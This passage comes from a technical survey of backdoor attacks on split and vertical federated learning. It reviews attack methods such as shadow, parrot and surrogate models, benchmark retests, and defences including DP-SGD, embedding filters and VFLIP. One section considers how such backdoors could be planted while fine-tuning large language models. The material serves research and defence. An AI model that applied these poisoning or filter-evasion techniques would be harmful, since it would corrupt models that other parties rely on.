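2. It runs each image through the clean copy and a triggered version through the backdoored copy. It keeps the pair of embeddings if the backdoor works.
3. It trains an autoencoder to turn the clean embedding of each pair into the backdoored one.
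4. During joint training, it passes half of the client's embeddings through the autoencoder before they enter its own layers, and sends the resulting gradients back to the client.

The surrogate attack did well mainly on MNIST, where its success rate reached 100 per cent at best. It reached 79 per cent on pictures of clothing with one network and the same on CIFAR-10, but did far worse in most settings. Success generally fell when the client held more layers. The autoencoder attack left main-task accuracy almost unchanged but rarely produced the target label.

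### Why gradients alone did not plant the trigger

Tajalli and colleagues explain the failures with the chain rule. Take one weight $w$ in the client's network, with $z = wa + b$, where $a$ is the weight's input. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,a$$

The server can influence the first factor, but the client's clean image determines $a$. If a weight's input is a pixel that is black in every clean image and white only when the trigger is present, then $a = 0$ throughout training, and no gradient from the server can train that weight to respond to the trigger. To reproduce a poisoned client's update, the server would have to correct for the difference between clean and triggered inputs at every layer, which it can't do without seeing those inputs.

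The argument rules out an exact copy of poisoned training, but not every backdoor. The first few layers of a network trained only on clean images may still pass on a visible trigger. If the server's layers have learned to recognise the trigger in that output, the client's layers don't need to learn anything about it.

Tajalli and colleagues think this is what happened on MNIST. The attack worked about as well on handwritten letters, and its success rate remained high when they cut the training set to 10,000 digits. It still did poorly on clothing with only five classes, so the number of classes doesn't seem to be the obstacle. A smaller trigger of four by four pixels succeeded at most 30 per cent of the time on MNIST, perhaps because less of it survived the client's layers.

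### Training the client to imitate a backdoored network

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic Poisoning*, also use an imitation client, which they call a shadow model, but they train the real client to produce similar embeddings. The attack has three stages:

1. **Steal.** During normal training, the server pauses after each client's turn, freezes its own layers and trains the shadow model on a small set of images, some with triggers and false labels. An auxiliary classifier trains the shadow model to separate triggered images from clean ones.
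2. **Finetune.** The server trains the shadow model and its own layers together, without the client, until the backdoor works well.
3. **Implant.** The server freezes both and trains a discriminator to tell the client's embeddings from the shadow model's. The client receives gradients that reward it for fooling the discriminator as well as for doing the main task.

The client still processes only clean images, so the chain-rule problem remains. The method probably works because two networks that encode clean images alike also tend to encode the trigger alike. The server's layers already respond to the shadow model's version of the trigger, so they may respond to the client's version too.

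The attack needed 500 images for MNIST and 2,500 for CIFAR-10. These are the results with the deeper of two client networks:

| Dataset | Main-task accuracy without attack | Under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 93% | 88% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 88% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 51% | 91% |

The attack was less successful on all four datasets when the client had fewer layers, whereas Tajalli and colleagues usually found the opposite. Yu and colleagues suggest that a larger client network has more capacity to encode the trigger. The attack also lowers accuracy by about five points, which a client might notice if it knew what accuracy to expect.

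### Replacing embeddings with poisoned ones

In *IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025), the server replaces a few of the embeddings it receives and does not change the client's task. To make convincing replacements, the server trains a "parrot model" on public images. After each round of normal training, the server freezes its own layers and trains the parrot model through them, so the parrot model learns to produce embeddings that those layers can use.

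If the server doesn't know how deep the client's network is, it trains parrots of increasing depth and looks for the depth at which the loss stops falling. It then runs public images containing the trigger through the chosen parrot to produce poisoned embeddings. In each batch of 32, it replaces one of the client's embeddings (about 3 per cent) with a poisoned one and changes that sample's label to the target. The attack remained effective in batches of 128, where the poison rate is 0.8 per cent.

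This is a dirty-label attack on the server's layers. The client presumably receives the gradient for the poisoned embedding and applies it to its own clean image, so its update for that image is wrong. With one wrong update in 32, main-task accuracy fell only slightly, from 87 per cent without an attack to between 84 and 86 per cent with one.

The parrot's depth had a large effect on the attack's success. Against a client with three convolutional layers, a one-layer parrot gave success rates of 3 to 19 per cent, depending on the trigger, while a three-layer parrot gave 72 to 99 per cent. When the parrot imitates the client poorly, the server's layers seem to learn a version of the trigger that the real client never produces.

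Xi and colleagues used 10,000 public images by default. They report that 2,000 were enough for nearly 90 per cent success in various scenarios, but this is very unlikely to hold for all four of their triggers, because two were below 85 per cent with 10,000 images in the main comparison and success fell as the public dataset shrank. Their figures for what appears to be the same experiment also vary by up to 13 percentage points, so small differences between triggers mean little.

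They also reran the earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. These results are for a simple patch trigger:

| Attack | Main-task accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning of the training data | 86% | 99% |
| Surrogate client | 80% | 12% |
| Autoencoder | 10% | 92% |
| Chronic Poisoning | 39% | 84% |
| IBAS | 86% | 97% |

The autoencoder's 92 per cent is not evidence that the backdoor works, because a broken model that gives every image the target label would score 100 per cent on the attack and 10 per cent on the main task. Chronic Poisoning had exactly those scores with another trigger.

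The rerun also conflicts with the original papers. Tajalli and colleagues found that the autoencoder preserved accuracy and that the backdoor failed, and Yu and colleagues reported 88 per cent accuracy for their attack on CIFAR-10. The networks and settings differ, so the table is better evidence for IBAS's own result than for the ranking.

### A server without labels

A server in U-shaped split learning runs only the middle layers, and the client keeps the labels. Pu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Dullahan*, attack this arrangement without interfering in training. The server behaves honestly, records the embeddings it receives in the last epoch, and changes its own layers afterwards:

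1. It trains a surrogate of the client's first layers on separate images, using a discriminator to make the surrogate's embeddings resemble the recorded ones.
2. It compares the surrogate's embeddings of images with and without the trigger. It selects the 50 numbers that change most and records their average values when the trigger is present.
3. It groups the outputs of its own layers into as many clusters as there are classes. It then runs a few known examples of the target class through the surrogate and its own layers to find the closest cluster. The centre of that cluster replaces the target label.
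4. It retrains its layers to produce that centre when the 50 values appear, and to keep their old output for ordinary embeddings.

The server never learns the labels of the client's samples, but it needs to know the number of classes and have labelled examples of the target class. It can tolerate some clustering mistakes because it uses only the centre of one cluster, while a passive party that poisons individual samples can tolerate fewer.

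Across three datasets and three networks, the attack succeeded 75 to 100 per cent of the time and reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. The surrogate did not have to be very accurate. When Pu and colleagues replaced the client's layers with one, the model classified 55 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the original. When the server didn't know the client's design, the attack still succeeded about 70 to 75 per cent of the time on two of the networks. It was sometimes unstable. With one network on MNIST, the success rate ranged from about 60 to almost 100 per cent depending on how many numbers the server selected.

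### Labels, inputs and the model as separate resources

An attacker can have the labels, the raw inputs or the rest of the model without having the other two. The attacks differ mainly in how they replace the resources the attacker lacks.

| Attacker | Labels | Raw training inputs | Part of the model | Substitute for what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive party in vertical learning | no | its own features | its bottom model | inferred labels |
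| Client in U-shaped learning | yes | its own whole samples | first and last layers | none needed for labels or inputs |
| Server in plain learning | yes | no | all later layers | similar images and an imitation client |
| Server in U-shaped learning | no | no | middle layers | similar images, an imitation client and clusters |

Liu, Wang and colleagues list Chronic Poisoning among attacks by servers without labels, but it belongs in the third row because its first and third stages compute a loss from the client's labels.

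Having the labels is therefore not enough for an attack to succeed. The server in Tajalli and colleagues' experiments mostly failed even though it had every label. Dullahan's server did better without any of the client's labels, by imitating the client's network.

In all the server attacks, the server used its own images in place of the clients' raw inputs. These images came from the same datasets as the clients' images, which favoured the attacker. A server might find similar photographs online, but it would struggle to find public records similar to those of a particular bank's customers.

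### Fine-tuning language models

Companies can also use split learning to adapt a large language model that is too big for their own hardware, with a cloud server running most of the layers. Liu, Wang and colleagues discuss backdoors in this setting, but according to them, none of the backdoor attacks they cover was designed for or tested on large language models. They consider the ideas behind these attacks "theoretically transferable", which is a conjecture.

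Liu, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which the attacker reconstructs private training text by combining embeddings with gradients. The attacker uses the public weights of a pretrained model to approximate the client's private ones, which works because fine-tuning usually changes the model only slightly.

The public weights could also help a server plant a backdoor, because they closely match the client's layers and might replace the parrot or surrogate model. The server might not need substitute inputs either. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, so its labels are the input text shifted by one place. In plain split learning, a server that receives the labels also receives nearly all of the text. The U-shaped arrangement withholds the labels from the server, though gradients can still reveal some of them.

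A dishonest client could also begin an attack easily, because it could write both the prompts that contain the trigger and the answers it wants. But the image experiments only test whether a trigger produces one fixed label, and a backdoor in a language model might have to produce a whole passage of text.

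## BVBench: the attacks retested under common conditions

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, BVBench, and used it to run nine published attacks with the same networks and training settings. On CIFAR-10, VILLAIN succeeded 10 per cent of the time, Naseri's BadVFL 15 per cent, LFBA 26 per cent and Xuan's BadVFL (written BadVFL* in the paper) 57 per cent. The original papers had reported between 85 and 99 per cent for VILLAIN and the two BadVFL attacks. Two other attacks succeeded around 90 per cent of the time in the same retest, so the low results don't apply to all backdoors in vertical learning.

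### One set-up for nine attacks

The attack papers used different networks, optimisers and learning rates, so a higher success rate could come from a better attack or from more favourable settings. In BVBench, every model trains for 50 epochs at the same learning rate with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. For images, each bottom model is normally ResNet18, a standard network, and the top model has two layers.

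Zhao and colleagues took the attack settings from the original papers. For datasets that a paper didn't cover, they reused its CIFAR-10 settings. They chose any missing settings through a small search on CIFAR-10.

More than half of the published attacks and defences have no official code, so Zhao and colleagues had to implement some from scratch. When an implementation didn't match the published results, they contacted the original authors. They report receiving no replies and finding no public response through web searches. A low score could therefore come from a weak attack, unsuitable settings or an error in the reimplementation.

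The benchmark adds five datasets whose features originally came from separate sources. Zhao and colleagues took them from two general benchmarks for vertical learning, *VertiBench* (2023) and *MARS-VFL*. Both papers attribute the shortage of real public data to privacy concerns.

| Dataset | Content | Parties | Classes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, cut in half | 2 | 10 | 60,000 |
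| Satellite | satellite images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KUHAR | motion-sensor records of human activities | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
| PTB-XL | heart recordings and patient data | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
| Vehicle | sensor readings from passing vehicles | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
| NUS-WIDE | features and tags of photographs | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |

These splits are more natural than cutting a photograph in half. But none of the five datasets concerns lending or advertising, the main uses of vertical learning.

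### Scores and chance

A trigger that does nothing scores about one divided by the number of classes on BVBench's measure of attack success. Because the main results average over all possible targets, a trigger that sends every sample to the same class regardless of the attacker's target gets the same score.

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of six of the nine attacks. BackSplitVFL is the constructed-vector attack by He and colleagues, and LMP is an embedding-space attack that Liu, Lyu and colleagues published in 2025.

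| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trigger with no effect* | *10* | *25* | *6* | *20* | *33* | *50* |
| BackSplitVFL | 88 | 100 | 72 | 99 | 88 | 82 |
| LMP | 92 | 69 | 36 | 58 | 96 | 100 |
| Xuan's BadVFL | 57 | 26 | 7 | 74 | 93 | 99 |
| LFBA | 26 | 21 | 8 | 78 | 95 | 98 |
| VILLAIN | 10 | 15 | 0 | 26 | 41 | 55 |
| Naseri's BadVFL | 15 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 37 | 50 |

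VILLAIN is close to chance on both NUS-WIDE (55 per cent) and CIFAR-10 (10 per cent), so the gap between the two figures does not show that it works much better on NUS-WIDE. Xuan's BadVFL does vary between datasets, from almost no effect on KUHAR to almost complete success on NUS-WIDE.

Naseri's BadVFL scored 15 per cent on CIFAR-10, but it could still have worked well on its one source class. The NUS-WIDE result is clearer because that dataset has only two classes, so the source class must be the one that isn't the target. If the trigger had worked on that class and the model had still recognised most samples of the target class, the score would have been close to 90 per cent. It was 50 per cent, which means that the attack failed.

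BAEVFL, an attack on encrypted training, scored 33.33 per cent on Vehicle and 5.56 per cent on KUHAR, which are one third and one eighteenth to two decimal places. A trigger with no effect would rarely match these fractions so closely if a separate model were trained for each target. More likely, the triggered samples all ended up in one class regardless of the target.

A score well below chance means the trigger makes the target label less likely. VILLAIN scored 0.04 per cent on KUHAR, so the model almost never gave the target label to triggered samples, even those that belonged to the target class. Poor selection can cause this. If the target class is rarer among the poisoned samples than it would be in a random selection, the model learns that the trigger is evidence against the target.

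VILLAIN also reduced main-task accuracy on KUHAR, measured as macro-F1, from 63 to 12 per cent. Four other attacks, including LFBA and Xuan's BadVFL, each lowered it by more than 20 points on the same dataset. A company might never deploy a model that poor, and the attacker would then have no predictions to manipulate. On Vehicle and NUS-WIDE, no attack lowered accuracy by more than half a point.

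### An attack that worked on every dataset

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no existing attack performs consistently well across datasets, but their results for BackSplitVFL don't fit this. It reached at least 72 per cent on all six datasets, and its lowest score was on KUHAR, where chance is under 6 per cent. If scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and complete success is 100, BackSplitVFL never falls below 64, while LMP falls to 33 on KUHAR.

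The conclusion is easier to defend if an attack must be practical to count as strong. BackSplitVFL lowered main-task accuracy on Satellite from 67 to 57 per cent, and an active party could easily detect its embeddings. The attacker also needs several samples they know belong to the target class.

That last requirement may partly explain its success. BackSplitVFL, LMP and the related attack PMP don't infer any labels, so they avoid selection errors. They averaged 88, 75 and 57 per cent over the six datasets, while the six attacks that infer labels averaged between 23 and 59 per cent. The three attacks that skip inference also put their triggers directly in the embedding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label knowledge.

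### Other retests give different rankings

Two other groups have rerun some of these attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for attackers who had to infer most labels, except that BackSplitVFL in BVBench used only known samples.

| Retest | VILLAIN | Naseri's BadVFL | Xuan's BadVFL | BackSplitVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, two parties | 10% | 15% | 57% | 88% |
| Cho and colleagues, four parties | 87% | not tested | 31% | not tested |
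| Liu, Lou and colleagues, one passive party | 99% | 100% | not tested | 16% |
| Liu, Lou and colleagues, four passive parties | 8% | 9% | not tested | 9% |

VILLAIN did far better than BackSplitVFL when Liu, Lou and colleagues tested them with one passive party, but far worse in BVBench. The active party had no features in the one-party test, so the attacker apparently held them all, which made the attack unusually easy. But the attacker's share of the features can't explain why VILLAIN failed with two parties in BVBench and succeeded with four in the test by Cho and colleagues.

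Differences in training settings are a more likely reason. Bai and colleagues built VILLAIN with a VGG network, a three-layer top model and plain gradient descent. Cho and colleagues used a similar combination and a stronger trigger. BVBench, however, changed the network, the optimiser, the learning rate and the depth of the top model.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the general gap between published and retested results to such differences. That explanation doesn't suit LFBA, which was originally tested with ResNet18, Adam and the same learning rate as BVBench, yet reached only 26 per cent on CIFAR-10 in the retest. The remaining differences include the extra layer in LFBA's original top model and the way BVBench averages over targets.

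The original authors also tuned their attacks. Bai and colleagues chose a different number of embedding swaps for each dataset, from 6 in a batch of 100 bank-marketing records to 40 in a batch of 1,000 loan records. KUHAR has 18 classes, so a batch of 128 contains only about seven samples of each. If BVBench reused Bai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setting of 14 swaps per batch on KUHAR, many swaps would have sent false embeddings for samples outside the target class.

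Whether to allow tuning depends on what the test is for. A passive party sees neither the model's predictions nor its own success rate during training, so it couldn't tune its attack on the real system, though it might practice on similar data. Published results are therefore closer to the best case, while BVBench's results are closer to what an attacker would get by reusing settings that worked elsewhere.

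BVBench also doesn't include every recent attack. *Silent Poisoning* (2026) reports high success rates for a framework that can attack through either the input or the embedding.

### Testing label quality directly

To measure how much label knowledge matters, Zhao and colleagues set the quality of the attacker's labels by hand and recorded how often LFBA succeeded. They call LFBA the best-performing attack in the benchmark, but they may mean only among attacks that infer labels, since BackSplitVFL and LMP did better overall. On the five natural datasets, LFBA averaged 60.1 per cent, just ahead of Xuan's BadVFL at 59.8 per cent.

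On Vehicle, reducing label quality by 20 per cent lowered LFBA's success by more than 25 per cent. Zhao and colleagues normally use "per cent" to mean percentage points. On Satellite, LFBA failed completely even with the true labels. LFBA's own label inference worked well on Vehicle but failed on Satellite and PTB-XL.

The Vehicle result fits the earlier log-odds formula, which implies that wrongly selected samples weaken the trigger more when there are few classes. For an ideal learner, the trigger is conclusive evidence of the target label when the attacker's selection precision is 100 per cent. At 80 per cent, it multiplies the odds of that label by only 8 with three equally common classes, but by 68 with 18.

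The Satellite results show that correct labels are not enough for an attack to succeed. Each of the 16 parties supplies about 6 per cent of the top model's input, and the dataset has fewer than 4,000 samples, so an attacker with a poison rate of 1 per cent could put its trigger on at most 39 of them. BackSplitVFL still succeeded every time on this dataset, so LFBA's problem was probably its trigger, which has to pass through the bottom model and then compete with the features of 15 other parties.

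It is harder to show that an attack needs good labels. LFBA scored 78 per cent on PTB-XL, where chance is 20 per cent, even though Zhao and colleagues say its label inference failed on that dataset. Liu, Lou and colleagues found something similar with one passive party, where VILLAIN's attacker inferred only about 22 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels correctly but the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

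Naseri and colleagues had already shown, in a test with labels for only some classes, that an attacker can succeed without labelling the whole dataset well. Zhao and colleagues measure label inference by macro-F1, which counts every class equally, so it is a poor guide to precision on a single target class. In the VILLAIN rerun, the model gave the target label to 99 per cent of the training samples that the attacker had changed. Most of those samples may really have belonged to the target class, or the trigger may have been strong enough to override their labels.

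BVBench doesn't show how many of the poisoned samples must be correct, because Zhao and colleagues ran the controlled experiment on only one attack and didn't vary precision separately from the number of correctly poisoned samples.

### The most common class is the easiest target

Results also differ widely between target classes, which the averages don't show. When Zhao and colleagues repeated each attack on Satellite with each class in turn as the target, almost all attacks did best on the most common class.

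The log-odds formula would suggest the reverse, because the same selection precision gives a larger gain for a rare class. But precision is easier to achieve for a common class, which also provides more samples to poison. If 70 per cent of samples belong to the class, even random selection is 70 per cent correct.

The attack may also appear to succeed because the trigger produces an embedding that the model can't classify reliably. The model may then default to the most common class, which counts as a success whenever that class is the target. Testing the trigger on a model trained without poison would show how much of the success comes from this effect.

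The imbalance was greater when the attacker tried to plant a backdoor for every class at once. BackSplitVFL succeeded 100 per cent of the time for the most common class and never for the other three, so its average was 25 per cent, the same as a trigger with no effect would score.

Some of this decline comes from the test's design. Zhao and colleagues kept the total number of known labels fixed and spread them over all the classes, so the attacker knew fewer samples for each target. The triggers can also interfere with one another. In some combinations the interference was mild, and in others it greatly reduced success.

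If most loan applicants are good risks, this bias would help an attacker get a bad loan approved but hinder one trying to make a competitor's customers look like bad risks.

### Unstable results and the advantage of embedding-space triggers

An attack can also work at one point in training and fail soon afterwards. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero within two consecutive epochs, then returned to 100 per cent two epochs later. Training with a different random seed changed the pattern.

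A researcher who reports only the last epoch may therefore record an unusually high or low success rate. An attacker has a more serious problem, because it can't see the success rate and the active party decides when to stop training. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting averages and variation across epochs and seeds, but in their own main results they give one figure for each attack and dataset. Small differences between those figures may disappear in another run. In the four-party retest by Liu, Lou and colleagues, Naseri's BadVFL scored 9 per cent on CIFAR-10, plus or minus 11 points.

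The advantage of embedding-space triggers is more convincing because it is large. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of parties on Satellite and found that attacks on the embedding consistently beat attacks on the input, whether the attacker supplied half of the top model's input or one sixteenth. They suggest that the bottom model weakens an input-space trigger before it reaches the top model, while an embedding-space trigger arrives unchanged.

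In the main results, embedding-space attacks mostly did better than input-space attacks. On KUHAR, all four input-space attacks stayed within about two points of chance, whereas the embedding-space attacks BackSplitVFL, PMP and LMP reached 72, 42 and 36 per cent. But on Satellite, VILLAIN's embedding-space trigger scored lower than three of the four input-space attacks, and on PTB-XL, the input-space attacks LFBA and Xuan's BadVFL beat every embedding-space attack except BackSplitVFL. Putting the trigger in the embedding helps, but it doesn't make up for poorly chosen samples or a poorly designed trigger.

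### Does a passive party know what the model is for?

BVBench appears to have given each attack whatever knowledge its original paper assumed, such as one known target sample. Zhao and colleagues object that a real passive party wouldn't have this knowledge, because the active party has no duty to describe the task. On this view, none of the nine attacks is practical, whatever its success rate.

An attacker without this knowledge would instead have to follow the workflow they propose, which is to cluster the samples, plant a separate trigger for each cluster, and learn what the clusters mean after deployment. The attacker doesn't know how many clusters to make, but too many is probably safer than too few. Splitting one class into two clusters produces two triggers for the same label, each planted on fewer samples, while merging two classes of equal size produces a trigger that can't help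 the model choose between them.

Planting all the triggers in one training run leads to the interference and the bias towards common classes seen in the multi-target tests. The attacker needs feedback to learn what the groups mean, but Zhao and colleagues reject attacks that rely on seeing the top model's output probabilities. These positions are compatible if the attacker sees only the resulting decision, such as whether the insurer accepts an applicant. That decision may reveal less than the model's answer. For example, an insurer could sort applicants into five risk classes but tell them only whether it will cover them.

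Zhao and colleagues don't build such an attack, so nobody yet knows how well it would work. Their workflow is a proposal for research.

The opposing view is that partners usually know the purpose of a joint project. Liu, Lou and colleagues write that the parties work together on the training objective and typically share a few data examples before they start. They give no evidence of how common this is, but working together on the objective is plausible for credit and advertising projects. European data protection law, which Zhao and colleagues cite as a reason to use vertical learning, also requires organisations to specify why they process personal data.

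Zhao and colleagues make a stronger case about individual labels. A phone company that supplies data for a bank's credit model would still have to infer from its own records which borrowers defaulted, for example by picking customers who stopped paying their phone bills.

Such guesses could still be useful. If 5 per cent of all borrowers default but half of the customers the company picks default, a trigger on those customers would multiply the odds of "default" by 19 for an ideal learner. To get bad loans approved, the company would need to target the common class, "repay", instead. Even if 99 per cent of the customers it picked repaid, the trigger would multiply the odds of "repay" by only about 5.

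## What the label holder can do

The active party can counter a backdoor by blurring the gradients from which a passive party infers labels, keeping suspicious samples out of training, or correcting the finished model and its predictions. It can also compare the embeddings it receives from every party, which no passive party can do. But it can't inspect the raw features or the bottom models. It also can't easily expel a suspect, because removing a party usually means rebuilding the system, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

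### Hiding the labels

A common way to protect labels is DP-SGD, a training method based on differential privacy. It shortens any gradient above a set length and then adds random noise. The parameter ε describes the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise.

Noise makes VILLAIN's test less clear-cut but doesn't necessarily defeat it. In the earlier two-class example, putting an aeroplane's embedding into a dog sample lengthened the gradient from 0.0025 to 0.5. Suppose the active party adds noise of length 0.1 at right angles to each gradient. The lengths become about 0.10 and 0.51, so the gradient grows by a factor of 5 instead of 200, and an attacker with a threshold of 10 would wrongly accept the dog. But an aeroplane's gradient still wouldn't grow, so the attacker could lower the threshold to 3 and tell the two classes apart again.

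Bai and colleagues found that VILLAIN's label inference still worked when ε was above 1. Below 1, both the inference and the main task became less accurate. They also tried gradient compression, in which the active party returns only the largest entries of each gradient. This had little effect, probably because those entries account for most of a gradient's length. For example, keeping only the two largest entries of the gradient (8, 3, 1, 1) reduces its length from 8.7 to 8.5.

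Cho and colleagues got better results from DP-SGD, at least against attackers who had to infer labels. These are VILLAIN's success rates with four parties:

| Dataset | Inferred labels, no defence | Inferred labels, DP-SGD | Known labels, no defence | Known labels, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 20% | 100% | 64% |
| CINIC-10 | 76% | 12% | 100% | 85% |
| Imagenette | 97% | 24% | 97% | 89% |
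| NUS-WIDE | 89% | 24% | 100% | 97% |
| Bank marketing records | 46% | 53% | 100% | 56% |

On CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy fell by less than two points. In the image results, DP-SGD seems to work partly by disrupting label inference, since it helps much less against an attacker who already has the labels. This can't be the only reason, because attackers who used Xuan's trigger selected their samples by the same method, yet DP-SGD left their success at 31 per cent on CIFAR-10 and raised it from 61 to 78 per cent on Imagenette. DP-SGD may also interfere with how the top model learns VILLAIN's trigger.

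The protection is also unreliable. When Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested DP-SGD against VILLAIN with two parties, it cut the attack's average success rate on CIFAR-10 from almost 100 to 23 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 39 points over five runs. It made no difference to attack success on their other three datasets, and it lowered accuracy on CINIC-10 from 75 to 58 per cent.

Liu, Xu and colleagues propose changing the network instead of the gradients. They move the cut between the bottom and top models closer to the input, which weakens the link between embeddings and labels. On CINIC-10, moving three layers to the top model reduced label-inference accuracy from 53 to 26 per cent for model completion and from 44 to 14 per cent for clustering, while main-task accuracy hardly changed. On MNIST, model completion still inferred 94 per cent of labels, down from 96, presumably because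 the digits form natural groups.

They call the method "zero-overhead" because the whole network stays the same size, but the active party does more of the computation. Liu, Xu and colleagues also warn that embeddings from earlier layers may reveal more of the passive parties' raw data. They recommend a compromise, combined with other defences. DP-SGD, gradient clipping, gradient compression and two methods that disguise the labels all worked better against label inference when the cut was earlier.

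The earlier cut was not tested against backdoors. It should help most against attackers who infer labels from embeddings, as in Naseri's attack, since attackers who start with enough labelled samples don't need to infer any. It may help less against VILLAIN, which still selected samples accurately when the top model was deeper.

### Screening embeddings during training

The active party can also look for poisoned samples among the embeddings it receives. Knowing the labels helps, because the embedding of a poisoned aeroplane image may look ordinary among all the embeddings but stand out among those of other aeroplanes.

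Naseri and colleagues tested anomaly detection as a defence against their own attack on CIFAR-10. For each party and class, the active party runs Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points separated from the rest after few splits as anomalies. It then leaves the most anomalous samples out of the top model's training. The attack's success rate fell from 85 to 34 per cent, and main-task accuracy fell from 77 to 75 per cent.

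This effect is larger than it may seem, because the attacker had poisoned 500 images and the same attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time with only 50. Unless the screening removed well over nine tenths of the poison, it must have removed the most effective samples. But Naseri and colleagues told the active party how many samples to discard, which a real active party wouldn't know. It could leave poison in by discarding too few or lose useful data by discarding too many. They also warn that the method needs a lot of computation when there are many samples.

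Adding noise to the embeddings requires no such knowledge. In the same experiment, noise with a variance of 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate to 58 per cent, and a variance of 1 reduced it to 42 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. But Bai and colleagues found that noise added against VILLAIN reduced main-task accuracy faster than it reduced the attack's success.

The difference may come from the trigger. VILLAIN's default trigger shifts many elements of the embedding together, which moved their sum by up to 3.2 standard deviations in the earlier calculation. If the active party adds noise as large as the natural variation, the shift is still up to 2.3 standard deviations. Naseri's small square has to pass through the bottom model, so it may change the embedding less.

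The label holder could also try to detect the swaps that VILLAIN uses for label inference, because the attacker sends copies of the same embedding for different people. Bai and colleagues considered having the server check for these duplicates, but concluded that the attacker could avoid detection by adding some randomness.

### SecureSplit's filter

Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, screen the joined embeddings of all parties without using labels. They call the setting split learning, but it is the vertical arrangement. In each round of training, the server does the following:

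1. It compresses each joined embedding to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
2. It expands the result to many dimensions again with a polynomial transformation.
3. It takes the median of each dimension as a centre and finds the radius $R$ of the smallest ball around it that contains half the samples.
4. It enlarges the ball and trains only on the samples inside it.

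The enlarged radius is

$$R_{\text{adp}} = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\Big) R$$

where $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed embeddings and $\alpha$ is 1.5 by default. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the radius grows by half. If $\sigma$ is 8.5, it grows by only a tenth, because Dou and colleagues take a large variance as a sign of poisoning.

Every new dimension is computed from the same two numbers, so the expansion can't restore detail lost in the compression, although they say it does. It can, however, stretch some distances more than others. For example, points at 1 and 3 are 2 apart, but their squares are 8 apart. This may push a group of poisoned samples outside the ball. In their tests, filtering the original embeddings with the smaller radius left VILLAIN with a 61 per cent success rate, compared with 6 per cent under the complete method.

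The main experiments used four clients, one of them malicious, and a poison rate of 1 per cent of all embeddings. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | No defence | VFLIP | SecureSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 76% | 17% | 6% |
| Naseri's BadVFL | 47% | 13% | 4% |
| Constructed vector | 72% | 9% | 7% |
| Attack adapted to SecureSplit | 79% | 15% | 8% |

Main-task accuracy with SecureSplit was between 83 and 87 per cent, no lower than without a defence. An attacker who adapts to the defence searches for the strongest trigger that the filter will accept. With three malicious clients out of eight, this attacker's success rate rose to 14 per cent, compared with 97 per cent without a defence.

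These results warrant caution for several reasons. The server processed batches of 5,000 samples, so each batch contained about 50 poisoned samples, which could form a recognisable group. An ordinary batch of 128 would contain only one or two. The adapted attack changes the trigger's strength but not its shape. The reported accuracy is also surprisingly high for the small fully connected bottom models the paper describes. Cho and colleagues reached only about 77 per cent on CIFAR-10 with much deeper image networks and the same number of parties.

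The biggest doubt is whether the filter works when a class is rare. It keeps samples near the centre, and all four test datasets have ten classes of roughly equal size. If 1 per cent of a bank's records are fraud, the genuine fraud cases could lie far from the centre, and the filter would then remove the examples the bank most needs.

Because SecureSplit's filter needs no labels, a server can also use it to defend U-shaped split learning. Dou and colleagues compared it in that setting with SafeSplit, a 2025 defence designed for clients that train one after another. Two of ten clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time without a defence, 32 per cent with SafeSplit and 4 per cent with SecureSplit. SafeSplit reduced the attack's success rate to 15 per cent on Imagenette, but SecureSplit did better than SafeSplit on all four datasets. Dou and colleagues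 designed SecureSplit, and defences often do worse when tested by the designers of a competing method.

### Checking each prediction against the other parties

VFLIP, the defence by Cho and colleagues, works after training. In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears alongside the other parties' target-class embeddings during training, but alongside their embeddings of other classes at inference. If dog is not the target class, the active party has therefore rarely or never seen a triggered embedding alongside three other parties' dog embeddings.

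To detect such combinations, the active party trains a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in missing parts of its input, on embeddings from the last round of training. It learns to reconstruct one party's embedding from all the others, and also from any single other party's. For each new query, the active party then takes these steps:

1. It predicts each party's embedding from every other party's embedding separately.
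2. If the real embedding is too far from a prediction, it counts one vote against that party. The limit is normally the average error in training plus two standard deviations.
3. It discards an embedding if the number of votes against it is more than half the number of parties.
4. It reconstructs all the embeddings from those that remain and gives the result to the top model.

With four parties, VFLIP cut VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87 to 3 per cent when the attacker inferred labels, and from almost 100 to 3 per cent when it knew them. The success rate of Xuan's trigger with known labels fell from 98 to 6 per cent. Main-task accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.2 points because clean embeddings also go through the autoencoder. The autoencoder's reconstruction also helps against small triggers that the vote misses.

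An attacker could try to train VFLIP's autoencoder to treat the trigger as normal by adding it to samples of other classes in the last round. Cho and colleagues found that this raised success against VFLIP only slightly and greatly weakened the backdoor itself. The backdoor weakens because these samples also train the top model not to associate the trigger with the target label.

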